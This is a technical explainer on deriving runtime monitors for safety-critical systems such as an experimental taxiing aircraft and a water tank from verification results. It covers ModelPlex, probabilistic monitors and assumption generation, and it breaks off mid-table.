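# Using pre-deployment verification results to decide what to monitor at runtime

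## What does verification before deployment leave open, and what can a monitor do about it?

Before developers release a safety-critical system, such as a flight controller or a chatbot, they verify it by proving properties of it, running it on test cases, trying to make it fail, and working through the ways it could cause harm. A verification result is whatever this work establishes, together with the conditions under which it holds. A runtime monitor observes the system or its surroundings after release and reports when a stated criterion is met. It may be a few lines of code, a trained classifier or a person with a checklist. No verification result covers every situation, and those it leaves out are natural candidates for monitoring.

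A camera-based perception system uses images to estimate where things are. If its developers test it in daylight and its users switch it on at dusk, the test results can be correct and still not show how well it works at dusk. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2022) compared US cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians. Cars with the feature had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes across all light conditions, but the feature made no difference at night on roads without streetlights. Kelley Blue Book reports, from the same study, a 32% reduction in daylight and a 33% reduction at dawn and dusk in areas with artificial lighting. A monitor should therefore track light levels rather than the time of day, because disabling the feature at sunset would lose most of its benefit on lit streets.

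In TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, a neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far an aircraft is from the runway's centreline, and a conventional controller then steers. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested it in more than 4,000 simulated runs at random times between 6 am and 6 pm, with random weather and starting positions. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. It did so in 55.2% of runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway. Almost every late-morning run succeeded, but the system consistently failed in the dim light of early morning, so a team that tested only in the late morning would have missed the problem.

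### What each kind of result leaves behind

A proof shows that a model of the system has some property under stated conditions. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write this dependence out for systems in which software controls physical machinery. Let *m* be the model, *x* the training data and other material from the design stage, *w* the real system and *e* the environment it meets in use. Let *Ĝ* be the guarantee for the model, *G* the same guarantee for the real system, and *A* the assumption that links them. Then, with ⊨ read as "satisfies":

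(*m*, *x* ⊨ *Ĝ*) and ((*w*, *e*, *m*, *x*) ⊨ *A*) together imply (*w*, *e* ⊨ *G*).

If *A* fails, the proof is still correct, but only about the model. An assumption is a condition that a verification result needs but nobody has established. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) recommends that engineers turn the assumptions into guards that run with the system and start a fail-safe action when an input violates them.

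That advice works only for assumptions somebody has written down. Li and colleagues found 423 assumptions in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of their labels for these assumptions, and sensing and perception together for 8.5%. Because the guarantees depend heavily on sensing, they read the low figure as a sign that authors leave such conditions unstated. Dusk is that sort of condition, so a monitoring list copied from a paper's stated assumptions will probably omit it.

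A statistical test supports a claim about how often a system fails. If a system completes 3,000 independent runs without a failure, we can claim with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than about one run in 1,000, provided future runs come from the same distribution as the test runs. If all 3,000 runs took place in daylight, the claim applies only to daylight. Dusk is then a gap, meaning a situation that the work before deployment did not examine, or examined too little to support a conclusion.

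Red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a system fail before attackers or ordinary users do, finds failures but gives no guarantees. Developers fix some of these failures. A harmful behaviour that they find but do not fully remove is a known failure. TaxiNet shows how a gap can become one. The search by Fremont and colleagues, which amounts to automated red-teaming, found that the aircraft veered off about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. Nobody on the testing team had known to look there. Retraining on a wider range of images fixed the time-of-day failures, and the best version from that round met the requirement in 83% of runs and left the runway in only 0.6%, but it still could not handle the intersection. The team then began a second round of retraining with extra images from that stretch. A developer who had to ship after the first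 round would have shipped a system known to fail at that intersection.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires developers to show that if erroneous behaviour they have found occurs in operation and could violate a safety requirement, the system will identify it and an acceptable response will follow.

Hazard analysis is the least tidy of the four because it can leave both gaps and assumptions. A team lists the ways the system could do harm and traces their causes and consequences, usually before much testing has happened. The list may include a hazard that no one went on to test, such as low sun hiding the centreline, which is a gap. The only safeguard against that hazard may be that the pilot will notice and take over, which is an assumption if no one has checked how quickly pilots notice.

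Combining verification results helps, but each kind of evidence still has its own weakness. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act through learned models, says that formal evidence is limited by the fidelity of the model it analyzes, statistical evidence by the sampling, and controlled tests by their coverage. It also warns against adding these kinds of evidence up into a single score.

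### The parts of a monitor

The University of York's guidance *Monitoring RAS operation* (RAS stands for robotics and autonomous systems) advises engineers to decide what to monitor by examining the assumptions and context of the safety argument. Its example is a visual sensor that needs a minimum level of light. To build that monitor, an engineer has to define four things. The signal is what the monitor reads, here the output of a light sensor. The criterion is the condition it checks, here whether the light is at least as strong as in the dimmest tests the system passed. The trigger is the threshold for acting, perhaps two seconds of light below that level, so that the shadow of a passing truck has no effect. The response might be a log message, a warning, or a fallback, which is a safer action or controller that takes over.

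*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also calls for specifying how often the signal updates, the deadline for the response, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. The deadline matters most, because detecting the event doesn't help once no safe intervention remains.

For TaxiNet, one could imagine three monitors. They are an illustration and do not describe Boeing's aircraft.

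| What the monitor watches | Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety property | Distance from the centreline, from satellite positioning | More than 1.5 metres | Brake |
| An assumption behind the property | Light level | Two seconds below the dimmest level that passed testing | Hand steering to the pilot |
| A known failure | Position along the runway, compared with the airport map | 200 metres before the intersection | Hand steering to the pilot |

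When Fremont and colleagues repeated the failing runs with the true position in place of the network's estimates, every run succeeded, so all the failures came from the network. Satellite positioning matters because a property monitor that took its distance from the same network would have had the same errors.

No row covers a gap itself, because nobody can write a criterion for a behaviour that nobody has imagined. Engineers can instead monitor the assumption that the present situation is within the limits of what they tested, and a monitor can often check part of it. Many of those limits should already appear in the operational design domain, which states the conditions in which the system is meant to work safely.

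### Why the property alone is often too late to watch

Runtime verification is the field that studies such checks most formally. Leucker and Schallhart define it in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (2008) as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. Their monitor reads a finite trace, a record of the system's states or actions so far, and returns a verdict, either live or from a recording.

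Model checking automatically examines every possible execution of a model, whereas runtime verification examines only the executions that actually occur. Runtime verification therefore needs much less computation and works even on a system whose internals nobody can inspect, but *Introduction to Runtime Verification* notes that its coverage is limited.

Leucker and Schallhart use three verdicts: true if every continuation of the trace would satisfy the property, false if none could, and inconclusive otherwise. For the property "the aircraft never leaves the runway", the verdict stays inconclusive while the aircraft is on the runway, because it could leave at any moment. The verdict becomes false only when the wheels reach the grass, so a monitor of this property is always accurate but gives no warning before the violation.

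One remedy is to monitor a stricter property, such as the 1.5-metre limit. The margin must leave enough time to detect the problem and respond before harm occurs. A car at 90 km/h covers 25 metres every second, so it travels 50 metres before a driver who needs two seconds to take over can respond.

The other remedy is to monitor the assumption. Daylight fades over many minutes, so a light sensor can detect the change before the first bad steering command. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, a 2016 study of a mobile service robot, proved the robot safe under assumptions about its surroundings and added a monitor to check whether those assumptions still held. In simulation, the proof and the monitor together kept the robot safe in a wider range of environments than the assumptions alone covered.

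However, early warning brings false alarms. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues stress in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that a violated assumption does not by itself put the mission in danger. For example, murky water that degrades an underwater vehicle's sonar violates an assumption, but the vehicle will not be harmed if there are no obstacles nearby.

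A monitor that checks an assumption can also warn too late. Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, relies on cameras alone, and Tesla equipped its cars with a system to detect when the cameras see poorly. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, identified nine crashes in such conditions, one of them fatal. Camera visibility was a sensible thing to monitor, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the detection system did not detect common conditions such as glare, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) states the general limit that periodic checks cannot protect an assumption that can fail arbitrarily fast before an irreversible action.

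### Rushby's runtime certification

Certification is the judgement that deploying a system in a particular context poses no unacceptable risk. Regulators traditionally base this judgement on the finished design. In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) proposed making part of it while the system runs. He argued that traditional methods work well, since accidents seldom happen under conditions that designers anticipated, and he expected the remaining software failures to come mainly from violated assumptions.

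Rushby proposed writing the safety argument as theorems of the form *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, *S* ⊢ *R*, meaning that requirement *R* follows from the design *S* and the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ. Once an assumption is written into the formula, engineers can look for evidence for it, work out what happens if it is false, or check it during operation. Rushby's approach was new because it took the monitored conditions from the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough in its context. ModelPlex, a later method, derives them from a formal proof.

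He also wanted anomaly monitors, which compare the running program with a record of its behavior in testing. An alarm means either a real error or a situation the tests never reached. When an untested situation is more likely, he suggested logging the event instead of starting a recovery. Engineers can then use the logs to find gaps in their testing.

Rushby argues that monitoring the detailed requirements of individual software units would achieve little for safety, since certified software nearly always meets them. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 bound for London stopped for lack of fuel while other tanks held plenty. Two computers managed the fuel. The one with the better health rating was in charge, but a fault kept its commands from reaching the pumps. The backup stayed off because the computers did not report that both had failed. The requirements themselves were wrong,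 so a check against them would have passed. A cruder, aircraft-level check that the pumps run at least once an hour could have caught the problem.

Two of Rushby's other cases count against monitoring everything. Near Perth in August 2005, a Boeing 777's air data unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although the restart procedure assumed at most one would be faulty, and the autopilot responded with wild manoeuvres. Rushby concedes that monitoring that assumption directly was not feasible, because faulty components are often hard to detect. In 1997, an Airbus A300 had a monitor that treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset the displays. The roll was real, and the pilots lost their displays while trying to recover from it.

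*Certified Control* (2021) describes a related difficulty in self-driving cars. A monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and protect the car across a wide range of typical conditions, but a conventional design cannot do all three. A monitor that uses the car's full perception system can do the last two, but is probably too complex to verify.

Each monitor therefore brings false alarms and added complexity, and sometimes new hazards. An engineer who collects the assumptions, gaps and known failures from a full verification campaign may have dozens of candidates and the means to build only some of them well. The engineer must then choose which should become monitors and justify that list to someone who suspects that the important item is missing.

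## How does a formal proof show what to monitor?

An engineer can take part of the monitoring list from a formal proof. The proof holds for the real system only while that system behaves as the proof's model allows, so a monitor can check each new observation against that model. It is hard to find a check that runs quickly enough and is still strict enough that passing it guarantees safety.

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) derives such checks with a theorem prover, a program that carries out logical proofs step by step. The method is for systems in which software controls physical machinery. A longer version of the paper, published in 2016, automates more of the derivation.

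### From the proof to a formula

The running example is a water tank with current level *x* and capacity *m*. A controller sets the flow *f* at least once every ε seconds, with positive values for water coming in and negative values for water going out. The level must stay between 0 and *m*.

In the model of one control cycle, the controller first picks any flow *f* between −1 and (*m* − *x*)/ε, the flow that would exactly fill the remaining space in ε seconds. The level then changes at rate *f* until the controller runs again. For example, with a capacity *m* of 10, a level *x* of 8 and a control interval ε of 1 second, the controller may choose any flow from −1 to 2. The model leaves the choice within that range open so that the proof covers any filling strategy that respects the limits.

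Let α stand for one cycle and α* for any number of cycles in a row. The proved statement is:

0 ≤ *x* ≤ *m* and ε > 0 → [α*] (0 ≤ *x* ≤ *m*)

The square brackets mean "after every possible run". If the level starts within its limits, every run of the model keeps it there.

The second step is to write down what it means for two consecutive observations to fit the model. Let *x* be the level at the previous reading, and let *x*⁺, *f*⁺ and *t*⁺ be the new level, the flow, and the time since the controller last ran. The observations fit if at least one run of the cycle leads from the old values to the new ones:

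⟨α⟩ (*x* = *x*⁺ and *f* = *f*⁺ and *t* = *t*⁺)

The angle brackets mean "after at least one run". Because the safety proof covers every run of the model, the real system only has to match one of them. Checking one cycle at a time is enough. If the tank started within its limits and every cycle so far has fitted the model, the whole history is a run of α*, and the proof guarantees that the current level is safe.

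A computer cannot evaluate this condition quickly, because it still contains a differential equation and an open choice of flow. In the third step, the theorem prover therefore tries to prove it for all values. The attempt has to fail, since plenty of readings do not fit the model, but along the way the prover turns each piece of the model into arithmetic. The choice of flow becomes an inequality, and the differential equation becomes its solution, *x* + *ft*. Whatever always holds drops out. What the prover cannot prove is what the monitor has to check at runtime:

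- −1 ≤ *f*⁺ ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε
- *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺
- *x* ≥ 0 and *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺ ≥ 0
- 0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ ε

The monitor only has to substitute measured values into the conditions. The last condition, on the controller's timing, is easy to overlook. If the controller runs 0.3 seconds late with the flow at 2, the level reaches 10.6, even though the flow was allowed.

Mitsch and Platzer give examples of mistakes an engineer could make when reading these conditions off the model by hand. One is to require *t*⁺ = 0 because the model resets its clock to zero in every cycle. This condition is wrong because the clock has advanced past zero by the time the monitor reads it.

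A monitor of the invariant, the property that the proof shows every cycle preserves, would warn too late for this tank. The invariant is 0 ≤ *x* ≤ *m*, so the monitor would raise the alarm only once the tank had overflowed.

### What each violation means

ModelPlex produces three monitors, which run at different moments in the control cycle.

The controller monitor runs after the controller chooses a command and before the valves move. Suppose the level is 8 and the controller commands an inflow of 2.5. The limit is 2, and a full second at 2.5 would raise the level to 10.5. The monitor discards the command and substitutes a fallback that the proof covers, such as draining the tank. This violation points to a fault in the control software.

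The model monitor runs when the next reading arrives. Suppose the controller commands an inflow of 1, which is allowed. After one second the level should be 9, but the sensor reads 9.4. Nothing has overflowed, but the reading doesn't match what the proof assumed. A valve may be leaking or the sensor may be faulty, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two. Reacting still makes sense because the rules allow an inflow of up to 0.6 at 9.4. If the unexplained 0.4 continues, a controller that follows the rules could bring the level to 10.4 within a second. Mitsch and Platzer add that frequent violations of this kind mean the model is inadequate and needs revising.

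The model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened, which may be too late. The prediction monitor therefore checks, before the valves move, whether the command would stay safe even if the real flow differed from the commanded flow by up to a stated amount. If that amount is 0.5, an inflow of 1 can bring the level to 9.5 at most, so it passes. An inflow of 1.8 could bring the level to 10.3, so it fails, even though the controller monitor would allow it. When the reading of 9.4 arrives, the tank is still safe and the fallback has time to work, because draining at a rate of 1 would bring the level to 8.9 or lower even with an extra inflow of 0.5.

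### Why deviation from the model needs a bound

If a burst pipe adds 5 units of water per second, a tank at level 8 overflows in less than half a second. A monitor that takes one reading per second cannot prevent this, whatever formula it uses. Mitsch and Platzer can therefore guarantee safety only if the real system stays within a stated distance of the model. Without that bound, their monitors still detect deviations at each reading, but the fallback can only limit the damage.

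The bound is itself an assumption, and the proof does not supply its value. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, says that some monitor thresholds cannot come from the formal model alone and proposes calibrating them with test evidence. For the tank, engineers could measure how much real flows differ from commanded ones. The bound would then be only as good as the tests. If the engineers ran them all in summer, they would miss a valve that sticks in the cold.

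Real sensors and clocks are never exact, so the condition *x*⁺ = *x* + *f*⁺*t*⁺ would fail at almost every reading and the tank would spend much of its time in fallback. Mitsch and Platzer therefore include the expected errors in the model before they prove it safe. Suppose the sensor can be off by 0.1, the real inflow can exceed the commanded inflow by 10%, and the clock can run 5% slow. At a measured level of 8, the highest permitted inflow drops from 2 to about 1.64, but the monitor now tolerates small discrepancies. After a command of 1, these errors could produce a reading of up to about 9.36, so a reading of 9.4 would still raise an alarm. Wider tolerances would reduce false alarms, but the tank would fill more slowly and more faults would go unnoticed.

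### How large the monitors get

Mitsch and Platzer derived monitors for the tank and for models taken from four earlier projects. The table gives the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in each formula. A dash means they reported no figure.

| System | Controller monitor, 2014 | Controller monitor, 2016 | Model monitor, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 84 | 78 | 1,111 |
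| Robot avoiding obstacles | 121 | 108 | – |
| Speed limit control for cars | – | 163 | 19,850 |
| European Train Control System | 153 | – | – |

The controller monitors are small, and the time to evaluate a formula grows only in proportion to its length. The model monitors grow much faster. The model monitor for speed limit control has 19,850 operators, partly because the formula was too large for the software meant to simplify it. The automated method of 2016 avoids much of the repetition in such formulas, but Mitsch and Platzer reported a model monitor from it only for the tank. In both versions, they derived a prediction monitor only for the tank. The monitors that check the software were the easiest to obtain, and there is less evidence that the method scales for those that check the physical world.

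These figures also don't measure how well the formulas protect a system. The only test of behaviour was a simulation of the tank, with a controller that ran every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the controller commanded too much inflow, and the controller monitor blocked the command. At 12 seconds an extra inflow began that was not in the model. The controller monitor alone would have missed it, but the model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, early enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe.

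### When the model includes chance

A single reading can contradict the water tank model. Many models include randomness, and then one surprising observation proves very little.

*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot that starts 10 units from its target. At each step it moves 0.01 forward with probability 3/4 or slips back by the same distance with probability 1/4. The distance to the target shrinks by 0.005 per step on average, which proves that the robot will reach the target with probability 1. The distance is a supermartingale certificate, a quantity whose expected change at each step proves the property. If part of the route is a slope where the robot slips more often, the proof may no longer hold. But the robot sometimes slips even on flat ground, so the monitor has to accumulate evidence over many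 steps.

The monitor tests the proof's condition by betting imaginary money that the robot will slip. It starts with a wealth of 1, and the odds would be fair if the robot slipped exactly a quarter of the time. If the monitor always stakes an eighth of its wealth, each slip multiplies that wealth by 1.375 and each step forward multiplies it by 0.875. While the condition holds, no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average, so sustained growth is evidence against the condition. The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the accepted probability of ever raising a false alarm.

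With δ at 1%, the threshold is 100. A robot that slips at every step triggers the alarm after 15 steps, and one that slips half the time triggers it after roughly 50. Lowering δ to 0.1% delays the alarm for the robot that always slips to 22 steps. The limit on false alarms covers the whole deployment, however long it lasts. Giacobbe and colleagues do not guarantee that the monitor will catch a violation, but they assess this by experiment.

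Their monitor checks only the condition that the proof relies on. The monitor in *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) instead checks whether the whole model still predicts the system. ("Alignment" here means the match between a model and reality, not an AI system's goals.) At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next states. The monitor scores this forecast against what happens and updates a range that contains the true average score with high probability.

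A score is hard to interpret without a reference point, so Henzinger and colleagues also built a version that compares two models. In their experiments, it could often identify the better one after a few hundred observations. Another version gives extra weight to the events that matter most for safety. For example, if the safety argument depends on the system never leaving a certain set of states once it is inside, a single exit deserves more attention than many small forecasting errors elsewhere.

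### Assumptions about inputs, and errors in the monitor

Developers often verify a component before they know what it will be connected to. They write an assume-guarantee contract, *A* ⇒ *G*, meaning that if the inputs satisfy the assumption *A*, the component's behaviour satisfies the guarantee *G*. They can prove the implication before release, but not *A*, because *A* concerns things outside the component. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) adds a monitor for *A*, so that the component either delivers *G* or raises an alarm.

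One example is a program that calculates the distance travelled from a list of GPS points. It assumes that each line of input contains one point, given as a time, a latitude and a longitude, that latitudes lie between −90 and 90, and that times never decrease. The monitor runs inside the program, so it receives the numbers only after a standard input library has processed them, and the library may have discarded information needed to check these assumptions.

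The monitor therefore needs verification too. Sokolsky and colleagues rule out false alarms by adding a second proof before release, which shows that every input that satisfies the assumption will pass the monitor once the library's effects are taken into account.

It does not rule out missed violations. Sokolsky and colleagues compare two versions of the program, both with the same monitor. The first reads one number at a time and ignores line breaks, while the second reads one line at a time. Suppose a new GPS sensor adds the altitude to each point, so that the first two lines are "100 48.1 11.6 520" and "101 48.2 11.7 521". The first version reads 520 as the next time and 101 as the next latitude, and the monitor raises an alarm because no latitude can exceed 90. The second version ignores the altitude and calculates the right distance.

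If the sensor stops sending line breaks, the first version still works, but the second treats the whole journey as one line, reads only the first point and reports a wrong distance without raising an alarm. The input format could include the total number of points at the end, so that the monitor can detect whether any are missing. Sokolsky and colleagues leave open how to work out in general which missed violations are harmful.

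Translating a correct monitoring formula into code can introduce errors. Mitsch and Platzer prove their formulas correct but leave the translation into machine code to future work. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) cites one tool for this step, Copilot-verifier, which checks the code that a monitoring system called Copilot generates.

### Using assumptions to reach a verdict sooner

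Assumptions can also reduce the number of inconclusive verdicts a monitor returns. In assumption-based runtime verification, engineers give the monitor a model of the system as well as the property, and the model rules out many possible futures.

Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta illustrate this with a water heater in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Infinite-State Systems*. The property is that whenever someone switches the heater on, the water eventually reaches 100 degrees. The monitor can observe the temperature and the switch but not whether the heater has failed. In the model, the temperature rises by 10 to 20 degrees per step while the heater is on and falls by a similar amount while it is off, unless the temperature is already at 0 or 100. A heater that is on stays on unless a fault occurs, and faults are permanent.

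If someone switches the heater on and the temperature goes from 0 to 20 and then to 10, an ordinary monitor can't reach a verdict, because the water might still heat up later. A monitor that uses the model reports a violation, because under the model the drop can only mean a fault, so the water will never reach 100.

The monitor can also use the model to predict violations. If the water has to reach 100 degrees within seven steps and is still below 40 after four, it cannot reach 100 in time even at the maximum rate, so the monitor reports the violation three steps early.

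The monitor checks whether the model has a run that matches the observations and satisfies the property, and whether it has one that matches them and violates it. If both exist, the verdict is inconclusive. If only the satisfying run exists, the property is conditionally true, and if only the violating run exists, it is conditionally false. Both of these verdicts assume that the model is right. If neither run exists, the observations contradict the model, and the verdict is "out of model".

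The monitor's verdict is conditional on the model's assumptions, so it can be wrong when they don't hold. If the temperature dropped to 10 degrees because someone poured in cold water, the monitor would wrongly report a violation. If the temperature then rose to 20 again, no run of the model would match, because a heater with a permanent fault cannot warm the water. The verdict would change to "out of model", and only then would the operator learn that the earlier alarm rested on a false assumption. A response that is hard to undo should therefore not depend on a conditional verdict alone.

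### Assumptions in robots and their plans

For an autonomous system, the model has to include people and surroundings, and assumptions about them can make a proof much faster. In *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) studied a cruise-control program that receives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. They wanted to prove that once the car has believed conditions to be safe, at every later point it will eventually believe so again or be braking. When they allowed any combination of the four facts, the model checker explored 949 states in about 20 minutes. When they assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once, the proof took 355 states and less than five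 minutes.

One approach generates both the environment model for the proof and the runtime monitor from a single description. The monitor therefore checks the same assumption the proof used, which is hard to ensure when different people write the model and the monitor by hand.

Ferrando and colleagues changed the program so that it never overrides the driver, to see what happens when the assumption fails. The proof still succeeds with the assumption, but without it the property is now false, because a driver who keeps accelerating in unsafe conditions can stop the car from ever braking. In a simple motorway simulator, they could make the car crash by accelerating when it was unsafe, and the monitor logged the violation at that moment.

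Logging did not prevent the crash, and it is not obvious what would have. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a deployed system could hand control to a human or a failsafe system after a violation. But here the human is violating the assumption, and a failsafe would have to override the driver, which the new program was not supposed to do. The monitor is probably most useful here during testing, when developers can use it to discover that their assumption about drivers is unrealistic before they rely on it.

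Robot missions depend on further assumptions because planning software works with a simplified map. The software divides the area into zones and computes a plan that provably achieves the mission's goals if certain assumptions hold. Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues point out in *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification* that the plan also depends on implicit assumptions about how the map relates to the world. The real situation has to match the plan's assumptions, and achieving the plan's goals has to achieve the real goals.

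Suppose a drone is searching for a missing person. In its plan, a zone counts as searched once the drone has flown there and taken a picture, but a picture taken while the drone is tilting may miss part of the zone. The drone then completes its plan, and the operator wrongly believes that it has searched everywhere. Gorostiaga and colleagues call this a silent mission failure.

Their monitor checks that the drone stays close to its target point and tilts by no more than about 3 degrees for as long as the camera needs to take the picture, which can be several seconds. It also measures how far the drone strays into any no-fly zone, and logs violations for analysis after the flight. The team tested the no-fly check on data from real flights with a small drone, and the analysis needed about 13.4 megabytes of memory throughout.

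In a second mission, the monitor acts during the flight. A simulated fixed-wing aircraft patrols three locations, and the monitor repeatedly predicts its path from its current position, the wind and a simplified model of the aircraft. If the predicted path passes too far from the centre of a location, the aircraft tries again. If the path misses the location entirely, the aircraft moves on to the next one. If the aircraft is drifting too far off course, it aborts the mission.

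The team gradually increased the wind. On the second trip to one location, the predicted error rose above 100 metres, and the system calculated new paths until it found one that worked. Later the wind became too strong, and the aircraft received a command to return to its launch point.

These tests show that such monitors can run on a small onboard computer, but they include no count of missed violations or false alarms. The prediction also assumes a simplified model of the aircraft, which can be wrong. The monitor adjusts one parameter of that model during flight to reduce the error.

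### What a proof cannot list

None of these methods produces a dedicated monitor for an assumption that nobody wrote down. *Engineering of Safety in Automated Safety-Critical Systems* (Aniculăesei, 2024) therefore has engineers define their assumptions about the environment during design and derive monitors from them, but the monitors still depend on which assumptions the engineers think of.

A model monitor can do somewhat better because it does not need a list of causes. If rain falls into the water tank, the level rises faster than predicted and the monitor raises an alarm, even if nobody wrote down the assumption that rain would stay out. It also raises an alarm for any other unforeseen cause that pushes a measured quantity far enough from its predicted value.

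The monitor fails when the readings are wrong but consistent. Suppose the tank's level sensor always reads one unit too low. The real level is 9 and the sensor reads 8. The controller commands an inflow of 1, and a second later the sensor reads 9, as predicted. The monitor's formula now allows another inflow of 1, but the tank is already full, and it overflows before any of the monitor's conditions is violated.

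The basic model uses the same variable, *x*, for the real level and the sensor reading, so it assumes that they are equal without stating this in the formula. The version with sensor errors states a limit on how far apart they can be, but the monitor cannot check that limit without a second, independent measurement of the level. If a camera and a neural network measured the level instead of a simple sensor, the error could change with the light, and no single number would describe it.

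## What can be monitored when the AI component itself cannot be verified?

The proofs in the previous section need a model of every part of the system. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to model a water tank, but nobody can write such a model for a neural network that reads camera images, because it would have to describe how any scene, in any light, turns into pixels and then into an estimate. Engineers can instead verify everything around the network and calculate which of its outputs would keep the whole system safe. A monitor can then check the network's outputs against that calculation at runtime.

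*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental system for steering a taxiing aircraft using a camera.

### The weakest assumption

They divide the system into two parts. *M*₁ is the controller and the movement of the aircraft, which engineers know how to model. *M*₂ is the camera and the neural network. If *P* is the safety property, the weakest assumption *A* is the condition for which the following holds for every possible *M*₂:

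*M*₂ ⊨ *A* if and only if (*M*₁ ∥ *M*₂) ⊨ *P*

The symbol ∥ means that the two parts run together. Any network that satisfies *A* keeps the aircraft safe. *A* is the weakest assumption that guarantees this, because every network that keeps the aircraft safe satisfies it. Requiring the network to be right every time would also keep the aircraft safe, but would rule out networks whose mistakes do no harm.

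This is an assume-guarantee contract of the kind described in the previous section, except that an algorithm derives the assumption instead of an engineer guessing it. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption, so they turn the assumption into a runtime monitor.

### How the algorithm finds it

The safety property requires the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centreline, which keeps it on the taxiway, and never to point more than 35 degrees away from the centreline. The 8-metre limit is much looser than the 1.5 metres that Fremont and colleagues required in their simulations.

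In the simplest version of the model, the aircraft is left of centre, centred or right of centre, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the centre line. It points left, straight or right, with boundaries about 11.7 degrees either side of straight. At each step the network estimates the position and heading, the controller commands "straight", "left" or "right", and the aircraft moves. With perfect estimates the modelled aircraft never breaks a limit, so any violation must start with a wrong estimate. In the rest of the analysis, the network may output any estimate.

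The algorithm has five steps:

1. **Compose the model with the error property.** The algorithm adds an error state, which the model enters whenever the aircraft breaks a limit. It then hides every signal that the monitor will not receive.
2. **Propagate errors backward.** Suppose the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, and an estimate makes the controller command "straight". The aircraft now leaves the taxiway whatever the network outputs next. The algorithm therefore counts the state before the departure as an error too. It repeats this until only an estimate can lead into an error.
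3. **Determinize.** With some signals hidden, the same sequence of estimates can leave the model in several different states. The algorithm merges these into one state. If any of them is an error, the merged state is an error as well.
4. **Complete.** Some sequences of estimates never occur in the model. The algorithm sends them to an extra state that allows everything, because it has no reason to restrict them.
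5. **Remove the error state**, along with every step that leads into it.

The result is a small machine that accepts exactly the safe sequences of estimates. At runtime, it reads the estimates one by one and aborts the run if it has no permitted step for the next one.

### Why some wrong estimates are harmless

The network has nine possible outputs in this model, but the controller has only three commands, so different estimates often have the same effect.

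| Command | Estimates that produce it |
|---|---|
| Straight | Centred and pointing straight; left of centre and pointing right; right of centre and pointing left |
| Right | Left of centre and pointing straight or left; centred and pointing left |
| Left | Right of centre and pointing straight or right; centred and pointing right |

If the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, only a left turn keeps it within the limits. Three of the nine estimates produce that turn, one correct and two wrong but harmless. If the aircraft is right of centre and pointing straight, it can safely turn left or carry on, so six estimates are acceptable.

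Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules like these from a version of the assumption that includes the true position. Developers know the true position behind each image during testing, so they can use the rules there to separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. Their industry partner already uses the rules to help write requirements for the network.

### What the monitor loses without the true position

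The aircraft needs the network because the true position may not be available in operation. The monitor therefore receives only the estimates, which can make it stricter.

Suppose the aircraft starts pointing straight, either in the centre of the taxiway or on the right, and the monitor has no information about which. The first estimate makes the controller command a right turn, which is allowed from the centre but takes the aircraft off the taxiway from the right. A monitor with access to the true position could permit the turn from the centre and block it from the right, but a monitor with only the estimates must abort in both cases. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that removing signals never makes the assumption more permissive, and that in the worst case no sequence of estimates is acceptable.

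The published TaxiNet model avoids this problem because the aircraft always starts on the centreline and every command has exactly one result. The seven states of the smallest monitor match the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach. The monitor in effect calculates where the aircraft is from the commands so far, so it depends heavily on the model of the aircraft. If a gust pushes the real aircraft sideways, the monitor keeps checking estimates against a position the aircraft has left. The satellite positioning suggested in the first section would detect this.

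### How large the monitor is and how often it aborts

Dividing the distance from the centreline into more intervals makes the model more precise, but also larger.

| Position intervals | States in the model | States in the monitor | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
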